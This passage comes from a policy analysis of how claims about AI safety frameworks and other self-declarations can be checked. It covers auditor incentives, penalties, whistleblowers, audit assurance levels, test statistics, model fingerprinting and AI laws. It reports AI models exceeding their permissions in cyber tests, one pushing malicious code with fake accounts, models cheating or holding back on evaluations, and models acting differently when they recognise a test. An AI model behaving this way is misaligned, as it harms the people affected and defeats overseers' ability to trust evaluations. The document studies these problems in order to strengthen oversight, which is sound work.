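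Gujarat's old safeguards were close to what reformers want for AI auditors: qualifications, a limit on how long a firm can serve one client, and a ban for dishonest work. The safeguards failed because nobody routinely checked whether the audit reports were true. The regulator thought so little of the audits that it barely used them, so auditors risked little by inventing numbers.

It is harder to say whether the choice of auditor or the method of payment matters more. Paying auditors from a central fund wouldn't help much if companies could still pick them, because auditors would still want a reputation for leniency to attract clients. If auditors were assigned but companies negotiated the fee, a company could still buy a cheap audit that included no measurements. Both reforms are probably needed.

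Re-checks are useful however auditors are paid, because they show which auditors are accurate. Duflo and colleagues found tentative evidence of this at factories still under the old system, where auditors reported more accurately after a recent re-check of one of their clients. The PCI council tests scanning companies before it approves them, but the approved scanners in the experiment still passed a faulty shop. A surprise test shop every few months would give scanners a reason to stay strict.

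Checkers need access as well as honesty. The auditors in Gujarat could walk through the factory and take samples, and they still filed false reports. The card scanners might have been honest and still missed the unencrypted card numbers, because they couldn't see inside the database. An AI auditor with full access could still file a false report to please a client, and an independent tester who has only the public version of a model could miss problems that version doesn't reveal.

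Accuracy also depends on skill. Random assignment and a central fund wouldn't have helped an untrained assessor at one of New Zealand's agencies notice a missing text description.

### A trial for AI audits

Repeating the Gujarat trial with frontier AI companies isn't feasible, because there are only about a dozen of them and nobody has a direct measurement, comparable to a pollution reading, for most of their claims. Rahaman and colleagues' method avoids both problems. A company could prepare many sets of records and test systems, some sound and some with a planted fault, such as a missing safety test, an altered result or a safeguard switched off for certain requests. The researchers would know which cases had faults and what the faults were, while the auditors would know only that some cases had them.

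The trial could independently vary how auditors are hired and what they can see. Half the auditors would work for a client that chose them and could hire them again, while the other half would be assigned at random and receive a fixed fee from a central fund. Within each half, some would see only what an ordinary customer sees and the rest would see internal records. A separate team of the company's own staff, who also would not know where the faults were, would assess the same cases. The trial needs this team to compare auditors with the declarant as well as with one another.

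About 40 faulty cases under each arrangement would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference if auditors found half the faults under one arrangement and 80% under the other. Since each case would count towards both comparisons, about 80 faulty cases in total could test both payment and access, as long as the effect of one didn't depend heavily on the other. The test would also need some sound cases, to catch auditors who report a fault every time.

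The hardest part would be making the commercial pressure real. An auditor who knows that researchers are watching may be stricter than usual, so the client would need actual future work to offer or withhold. The trial would also test auditors only on the kinds of faults that somebody thought to plant, so it couldn't show whether they would notice a dangerous ability that everybody else had missed.

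## Whether penalties and exposure can replace routine checks

Defenders of self-declaration would rather rely on the fear of getting caught than on routine checks. How well that fear deters false declarations depends on how much the declarant gains from one, how likely punishment is, and how severe it is.

### The deterrence condition

In purely financial terms, a false declaration pays when

G > qL

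where G is the gain from making it, q is the chance of getting caught, and L is the total loss if caught. The loss includes fines, lawsuits, lost contracts and damage to reputation.

Suppose an AI developer would lose $50 million by admitting that its model falls short and delaying the release to fix it, and that the maximum fine for a false declaration is $1 million. Even if the developer were certain to be caught, it would be $49 million better off lying and paying the fine. Better detection therefore can't make the fine a sufficient deterrent by itself. The developer would also have to face more than $49 million in other losses for lying.

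| Chance of getting caught | Total loss needed to deter | Loss needed beyond the fine |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50 million | $49 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $99 million |
| 10% | $500 million | $499 million |
| 1% | $5 billion | $4,999 million |

California's $1 million cap applies to each violation, so the state could add fines together, but with a one-in-ten chance of detection it would need 500 of them for deterrence. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, but even that maximum would have been too low.

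A loss of $499 million is about a year's revenue for a company just above the threshold for SB 53's full duties. For a company that earns $20 billion a year, it is only 2.5% of revenue, but a delay would probably cost such a company far more than the $50 million the example assumes, since it earns that much in less than a day. A small company can't lose more than it is worth. If a start-up is worth $300 million and has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, its expected loss can't exceed $30 million, however large the penalty.

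Many executives wouldn't sign a false declaration even if it were profitable, and some would worry about their own careers more than the company's profits. The condition also applies poorly to honest mistakes, since a declarant who believes its declaration doesn't expect to be punished. Penalties can still reduce mistakes if they make people check more carefully. California exempts a false statement only if it was both reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that tested its model carelessly may not be protected.

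### accessiBe and automatic conformance

accessiBe sells accessWidget, a plug-in that adjusts web pages for disabled visitors. According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of accessiBe Inc*, the company claimed that one line of code would make a website meet 30% of WCAG's requirements immediately, and that its AI would deal with the other 70% within 48 hours. The standard plan cost $490 a year. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the tool had in a number of cases failed to fix basic parts of a page, such as menus, headings and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had paid for reviews that looked independent.

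In April 2025, the FTC approved a final order settling the case. The order requires accessiBe to pay $1 million and bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its automated products can make any website conform to WCAG.

The payment was small for a company that claimed on its home page to be trusted by 167,743 businesses. If only a tenth of them had paid the standard price for one year, accessiBe would have earned about $8.2 million. Some commenters on the proposed order wanted a larger payment or one that reflected wider harm, but the FTC (2025) left it unchanged. The restriction on future claims may have cost accessiBe more, because automatic conformance was its main selling point.

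Critics had exposed the problem years earlier. *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) lists press coverage from 2021 onwards, including a report that a blind advocacy group had banned the company from its national convention. The FTC's complaint cites a company video viewed in October 2022, so investigators probably had evidence of the claims more than two years before the FTC announced the case in January 2025. accessiBe had sold the plug-in since 2019, even though anyone with the right expertise could test a website that used it. In the deterrence condition, q therefore has to be the chance that exposure leads to a loss, which can be much lower than the chance that somebody notices.

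A critic who exposes a vendor also risks being sued. Roselli, an accessibility specialist, reports that AudioEye, another company in the field, sued over the criticism in 2023 and later dropped the case.

The law firm Fredrikson reports that scores of companies using accessiBe's plug-in have also faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites. A shop that declared conformance after installing the plug-in may have acted in good faith, but its disabled customers still couldn't use the site.

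### MORSECORP's two scores

In January 2021, the defence contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 for its own security to the Pentagon, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. The consultant found that the company missed about 80% of the requirements by weight, rather than the roughly 2% it had claimed.

MORSECORP didn't correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed the company. It admitted these facts when it settled the case for $4.6 million in 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The admitted facts don't establish whether anyone at the company knew the score was wrong when they submitted it, but the company left it on file for 11 months after the consultant reported the error.

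The law firm Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) describes this settlement as the first based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. The settlement therefore penalized a failure to correct a declaration, which matters in fields where products and rules change often.

The consultant reported to the company, so its check didn't alert the government. The case began when Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, sued in January 2023, according to the law firm Foley (2025). He used the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf when they believe somebody has made false claims for government money.

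A settlement of this size could deter some contractors. Troutman Pepper Locke cites an upper estimate of $593,800 for what a small firm could save by not meeting the requirements. A $4.6 million loss would outweigh that saving if the chance of getting caught exceeded about 13%. A firm that would lose its contracts by admitting a low score has more to gain from lying, so the chance of getting caught would have to be higher to deter it.

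### What whistleblowers add

Whistleblowers can expose facts that no outside test would reveal, such as a consultant's report that management has ignored. They are most useful against deceit and errors the company knows about, and much less useful against sincere mistakes, because nobody inside realises there is anything to report. This was the case when New Zealand's agencies failed to notice missing image descriptions.

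Berich received $851,000, or 18.5% of the MORSECORP settlement. The False Claims Act entitles successful whistleblowers to between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, which represented Berich. An employee of an AI company could seek the same reward if the company had made a false claim for government money, but not if it had only made a false statement to the public about a safety framework.

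California protects AI employees who report false safety statements, but the remedies are mainly for retaliation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organisation LawAI, explains that any employee with reasonable cause to believe that a large developer has made a materially false statement about its framework, or isn't following it, can report this to the authorities. Staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents can also report certain catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken. The developer must give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and update its board quarterly on what they report.

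The protection leaves out contractors and employees of outside evaluation organisations, although both may see test results that the public never sees. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) likewise reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law must point to a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, though a whistleblower who sues can also win damages.

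The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would help in some of these cases. It would cover contractors and protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" without applying SB 53's casualty threshold. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, with double back pay and compensation. In June 2026, senators proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the act, says the Senate and House versions are still pending.

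The bill has a gap directly relevant to safety frameworks. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that it covers violations of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported only that a company had broken SB 53 would still depend on California's protections. The bill also leaves out staff of independent evaluators who don't work for the developer. Limits on coverage like these can decide many cases. Gitau and colleagues cite two senators' complaint that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under a corporate fraud law, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary.

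Money is a particular obstacle to whistleblowing in AI because staff often hold valuable shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If California paid whistleblowers 15% to 30% of a $1 million fine, the reward would be $150,000 to $300,000, well below what Kokotajlo stood to lose. Small fines therefore weaken the incentive to report violations as well as the deterrent against committing them.

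Both analyses of the federal proposals come from people who campaign for stronger protection. The financial risk they describe is real, but a few prominent cases don't show how often AI staff know a declaration is false and keep quiet.

### When companies keep promises to police themselves

Evidence from industrial pollution suggests that companies behave better when someone monitors them. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to regulate themselves, using the period from 1993 to 2003.

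Sites were more likely to follow through on commitments to self-regulate when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Sites with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional enforcement.

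The threat may not have made sites worse, because those that volunteered without being threatened may already have cared more about compliance. Unlike the Gujarat trial, the study wasn't randomised, and the sites it compared differed in many ways.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, a companion study by Toffel and Short, found that sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. But it found strong evidence of both effects only at sites with clean records, and none at sites with worse ones. A promise of self-policing is therefore most believable from organisations that already have a good record, and a regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every site that made the promise would be taking a risk with those that have worse records.

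Surveillance can also come from outside government. In an article about the 2010 study in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Ruvinsky quotes Short as saying that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs". The Midas Project does this for AI, but it can read only what companies publish, whereas Clean Air Act regulators could inspect a site. AI companies made their first safety promises voluntarily, a point in their favour given Short and Toffel's results, but they have been under much less surveillance than the industrial sites that kept their promises best.

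### Fewer and vaguer declarations

Penalties might make organisations declare less, but the remaining declarations can be more reliable if the penalties deter a larger share of untruthful declarants than truthful ones. In the earlier illustration with 1,000 organisations, 285 of the 705 declarations were true, or about 40%. Suppose a new penalty persuades half of the truthful declarants and nine-tenths of the untruthful ones to stay silent. About 142 true declarations and 42 false ones remain, so about 77% are true. If the penalty deterred half of each group instead, the share would stay at 40% and readers would have fewer declarations to go on.

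Vagueness is more harmful, because a company can keep making a declaration after removing anything that could prove it false. A company that promises to publish a particular risk assessment can be accused of not publishing it, as Forlini reports happened to OpenAI, but one that promises "appropriate" transparency is much less likely to face such an accusation. If the law punishes false statements but not vague ones, cautious lawyers will advise companies to make vague ones.

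Some events since SB 53 passed fit this concern. Anthropic, for example, produced a thinner framework for legal compliance. Ambiguous wording also helped OpenAI defend itself in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that Fortune reported, but the company had written the disputed sentence before SB 53 became law.

Other evidence suggests that vagueness has causes besides liability. xAI dropped its commitment to outside testing a month before California's governor signed the bill, and most Austrian accessibility statements used the loose category of partial compliance even though there was no obvious penalty to avoid. Organisations evidently become vague even without the threat of a fine, so it is hard to tell how much of the vagueness in AI frameworks comes from liability.

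A better test would compare frameworks from before and after SB 53 took effect. Readers who didn't know each framework's date could count the commitments that are specific enough for an outsider to prove a breach. If the count fell more at companies above the law's revenue threshold than at those below it, liability would be a likely cause. With about a dozen frameworks, though, one company's rewrite could change the result.

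### Where penalties could be enough

Penalties have the best chance of replacing routine checks where outsiders can easily prove a specific declaration false, punishment follows quickly, and the total loss exceeds G divided by q. The harm should also be small enough to put right afterwards, as when a customer can get a refund for a plug-in that doesn't work. Penalties come only after the false declaration, and no fine can reverse a harm such as a biological attack.

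Penalties and exposure could come close to replacing routine checks of app privacy labels if stores used traffic tests to punish false labels, because the tests are cheap and a store could remove an app within days. Defence contractors face larger penalties, but catching a false score may depend on an employee reporting it, as Berich did.

Frontier AI companies currently face small fines, and much of the evidence about their declarations is private. Exposure can still affect them. A month after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). But supporting a tougher law costs a company much less than delaying a model, so this isn't evidence that reputational damage could make up for the missing $49 million or more.

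An app store could test directly whether penalties work without routine checks. It could randomly divide 4,000 developers into four equal groups:

1. The first group receives no new warning.
2. The second learns that a false label will lead to removal from the store.
3. The third learns that the store will test a random tenth of its apps each month and publish the results.
4. The fourth receives both warnings.

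The store would have to carry out its threats. After six months, it would secretly run the same traffic test on apps from all four groups. If labels improved as much in the second group as in the fourth, the threat of removal would have worked without routine checks. If they improved only in the fourth, developers would need to face both the penalty and a realistic chance of getting caught before they improved their labels.

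## What an outside party can establish about an AI system

No single test can check an AI company's declarations about its safety framework, because they include several kinds of claim that need different evidence. An app store, by contrast, can run the same traffic test on every app it sells.

### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Access a checker needs | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran a test | Dated logs and the test's settings | The company may have run the test badly, or left out others |
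| The score was below a limit | The same model version, questions and scoring rules | The model may be able to do more than the test drew out |
| A safeguard works | Permission to attack it, ideally with details of its design | Somebody else may find a way around it |
| The public is using the tested model | Technical evidence from the live service | The filters, tools and instructions around the model may differ |
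| The company followed its own decision process | Decision records, drafts and staff interviews | Staff may have written the records to fit the decision |

It is easiest to check that a company ran a test, because test software usually keeps a log. But a company can overlook some of its own logs. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some relevant transcripts, which staff came across while assembling material for an outside review by METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

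Outsiders often can't repeat a published test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on in-house methods, large amounts of computing power or settings that the public service doesn't offer. Similar practices are common across the industry, according to the analysis.

Even a repeatable score may not measure the ability it is supposed to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has caught models cheating on its capability tests, and it treats its count of cases as a minimum. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A score below a danger limit may instead understate the model's ability, because the model may have held back.

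For an outsider to check such a claim, the company also has to state its limit in advance. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its second threshold for biological risk, partly because no plan that expert teams produced with a model's help scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but asked what higher score would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, an outsider could reproduce every result and still not know whether Anthropic had applied an existing limit or chosen one afterwards.

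To check a safeguard, testers have to attack it. They may also need a version of the model without safeguards to see how much harm the safeguards prevent, and such tests can be dangerous. AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

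Anthropic paused some outside cybersecurity tests, and it kept a later model, Mythos 5.1, out of British pre-release testing (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, but a checker that needs the company's permission can lose access at any time.

Outsiders can learn least about how a company makes its decisions. Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos Preview that rated the overall risk as very low, but it removed text that it considered dangerous to publish or commercially sensitive. Its internal stress-testing team could read the removed text. An auditor with the full report, earlier drafts and access to staff who disagreed could establish whether the company had followed the required steps, but whether its judgement was sound would remain a matter of opinion.

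### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much an auditor can see and how much they have to take on trust. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the level below, plus more.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
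| AAL-2 (moderate) | Some of the models' internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Carelessness; selective reporting of good results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | All models in full; any process, decision or relevant employee, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major undisclosed training | Deception that involves tampered monitoring, compromised chips or collusion |
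| AAL-4 (very high) | Tamper-evident records of all computing; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by separate teams | Almost nothing | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade the checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it applies to one system and goes out of date quickly.

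At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check that the model they examined is the one the public is using, and ask staff how they made decisions in practice. An auditor at this level could confirm that a company had followed its own rules for a particular release. Audits at the two lower levels are much better at catching mistakes than fraud, so they offer limited reassurance to a reader who suspects a company of lying.

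At AAL-3, the auditor follows the company's major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company has to pay for the audit. AAL-4 is based partly on how arms control treaties are verified. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI between the United States and China.

A January 2026 paper estimates, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of existing practice and recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when it was published, but it suggests that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if companies and funders invested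 soon.

### What outsiders have tried since

METR ran a substantial pilot soon after the proposal appeared. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This included the models' raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also shared private information, such as how they used these models internally.

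METR concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. An outsider with access only to the public products couldn't have assessed that risk.

The pilot's assessment period lasted only a month, which is typical of AAL-1, but the information about internal use was closer to what an AAL-2 auditor would see. METR also stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Readers of a redacted report need this kind of assurance from someone who has seen the full version. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October 2026.

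In 2026, outside testers with deep access to OpenAI found gaps in how the company monitored its own AI agents. They hadn't verified the company's fixes when Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) reported the findings that October. AVERI, the institute Miles Brundage leads, planned audit pilots when it launched, though Brundage describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as mainly a think tank.

### What 300 clean trials prove

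Suppose a checker sends 300 requests to an AI system and it handles all of them safely. If the system's true failure rate is r, and the trials are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^300. This chance falls to 5% when

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A checker who runs 300 trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the rate were higher, 300 trials would reveal at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit after n trials without a failure at roughly 3/n.

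A failure rate below 1% may be good enough for a system that recommends films, but it could still mean up to 10,000 failures a day for a service that handles a million daily requests.

Rare catastrophes are much harder to rule out. If a system does something disastrous once in a million requests, 300 trials have a 0.03% chance of revealing it, but a service of this size would do it about once a day. A checker would need roughly 3 million clean trials to show that the rate was below one in a million. That many trials may be impractical if each one takes an AI agent several hours.

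The calculation also fails if the trials aren't independent. A checker might try 30 situations ten times each. If the system always behaves the same way in a given situation, the 300 trials give no more information than 30, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 10%.

Selective reporting can mislead a checker who sees only the published result. A system that fails on 1% of requests has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-request test without a failure. If the company runs the test 20 times on fresh requests, it has about a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. The checker therefore needs logs that cover every run.

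Even a perfect random sample is a poor guide to how a safeguard will hold up against attackers, because they don't choose requests at random. A safeguard that fails on one harmful request in 10,000 has a 97% chance of passing a 300-request test, but an attacker who automatically tries 10,000 variations has about a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse that variation and post it online, and the safeguard may fail nearly every time someone else uses it.

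Measuring how much effort a successful attack takes is more informative than recording only whether one succeeds. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that every system AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass. But the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase. A figure in hours tells a company how much skilled work an attack takes, although a more inventive team might need less time.

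### When findings should expire

A company can change an AI system's behaviour without retraining the model. Brundage and colleagues list many ways to do this, including new standing instructions, looser filters, access to more tools and different rules for which model answers which user. They call this "configuration drift". An auditor may also test a special copy of the system that never matched the public version.

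They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and automatically withdraw the finding if any of them stops being true. For example, an auditor might write that a finding about cyberattacks lapses after six months, or sooner if the company retrains the model, gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Under a condition like this, Google would have had to record whether its Deep Think update involved a new model, which was the point it disputed with The Midas Project.

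The auditor has to choose carefully which changes to a system cancel a finding. If every small change does, the finding might last only a few days, but if only major releases do, a company could make the system much riskier through a series of small updates. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the checks to the speed of change, with periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as company governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring of the live system.

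Automatic monitoring has statistical limits too. Suppose an update raises a system's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.5%. A rerun of 300 requests would show no failures about 22% of the time, so the auditor could miss the increase.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may work out that it is being tested, so unlike a kettle, it may not behave the same way in a laboratory as it does in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases.

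This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. In its own investigation, Anthropic came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour by looking for signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much awareness of a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

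Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it treats a situation as a possible test, and that it does so in 96% of trials. Only 12 of 300 trials would then provide evidence about its behaviour in situations it treats as real. If it passed all 12, the upper limit on its failure rate in those situations would be about 22%, rather than the 1% calculated from all 300 trials. This is a worst case, and the evidence on real models is mixed.

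*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar decisions during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing the test's purpose to it did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

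*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment showing that a hint could make a model look much better. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers one task. The added line described what the benchmark measured, so the result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's finding that what a model believes a test is for matters more than whether it knows it is being tested.

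The same uncertainty applies to AISI's incident with Mythos 5. Newer models behaved better in follow-up work, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness of the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but an improvement that depends on recognizing a test might disappear in real use.

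Checkers can't rule out that a model has recognised a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 didn't always put such awareness into words. Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) therefore examined both whether models could tell tests from real use and whether they tended to do so.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators now need to examine models' internals, because tests that use only inputs and outputs are becoming less reliable for behaviour such as deception. Apollo runs evaluations and would benefit from more access, but Anthropic's 43% figure supports the argument, since nobody could have produced it from the model's answers alone. Another option is to compare tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. Only the company holds those records,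 so an outsider would need access to them and safeguards for users' privacy.

### Proving which model is running

An auditor may examine a model thoroughly and still not know whether the company offers the same model to the public. Three techniques could help auditors check this.

*Signed records.* A computer can reduce a model's files to a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters a single character. At the time of the test, the company signs a dated record of the hash with a secret digital key. If each new record also includes the hash of the previous one, nobody can remove or rewrite an old entry undetected once an outsider holds a copy. But a signature proves only that a record hasn't changed since the company signed it. The company could sign a false record, or sign a true one and then run a different model.

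*Model fingerprints.* An auditor can check whether a public service runs the tested model by asking both the same questions many times and comparing the patterns in their answers. If the tested model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time and an altered model does so 60% of the time, about 170 repeats would give the auditor a four-in-five chance of noticing the change. The auditor can do this from outside the company, but will miss changes that don't affect answers to the chosen questions. The auditor also has to keep the questions secret and disguise them among ordinary requests, because a company that knew them could send them to the tested model while other users got a different one.

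*Trusted hardware.* Some chips can compute a hash of the software they load and sign it with a key built into the chip. An outsider can then compare the signed hash with the hash of the audited software. This process, called hardware attestation, gives the most direct evidence of what is running, but the outsider has to trust the chip's design and manufacture. The company also has to show that users' requests go to the attested chips.

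Brundage and colleagues treat fingerprints as an AAL-2 method, which they expected to be ready by mid-2026 if companies agreed on standard methods and ways to protect their secrets. They place cryptographic records of training and computing at AAL-3 and hardware attestation at AAL-4, so neither was ready for a full audit in January 2026. In a small trial of related technology, OpenMined, Anthropic and AISI had used secure areas on Nvidia chips to run evaluations without exposing either side's secrets, but so far only on small systems that weren't in public use.

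Matching model hashes also don't cover the filters, tools and standing instructions around the models. To cover configuration drift, the company would have to sign and measure those too, and repeat this whenever it changed one.

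## Rules and mechanisms that would make AI declarations meaningful

Auditors can use techniques for examining a model only if someone requires the audit, pays for it and acts on the result. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that partly meet these conditions. Six companies have also promised the White House to hire outside auditors, but no law makes them keep that promise.

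| Rule | Who declares | Who checks | What the public sees | After a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | The developer | Nobody routinely | The safety framework and a summary of risk tests for each new model | A fine of up to $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer | Nobody routinely | Much the same as in California | A fine of up to $1 million for a first violation |
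| Illinois's SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | An auditor the developer hires each year | The same, plus the audit report with redactions | A fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | An entry in an EU database for most listed systems | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | The developer | The EU's AI Office and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
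| White House accord | The company | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing specified | No penalty under the accord |

### The three state laws

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. For each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, according to the text archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer can meet the last requirement by stating that no outside evaluators were involved.

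New York's legislators, like California's, dropped an audit requirement. As introduced, the RAISE Act would have made large developers hire third-party auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers must file a disclosure statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The office can consider further reporting and publication requirements, so New York could ask for better evidence without passing another law.

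Like California, New York forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

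The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the law doesn't limit how many years they can work together. The auditor judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with a framework the developer wrote. State officials have a right to see only the redacted report, so the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what the developer removed.

Illinois can fine a company for breaking its own framework as well as for making false statements about it. A company therefore can't escape punishment for a broken promise by saying nothing about it. But the rule also gives companies another reason to promise little.

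### The European Union's rules

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system signs a declaration of conformity and keeps the technical documents for ten years. Most providers of systems on the Act's high-risk list will base the declaration on their own assessment, a procedure called internal control. Biometric systems need independent assessment by a notified body unless the provider has fully applied recognised standards. AI built into products such as lifts or medical devices goes through the assessment procedures for those products.

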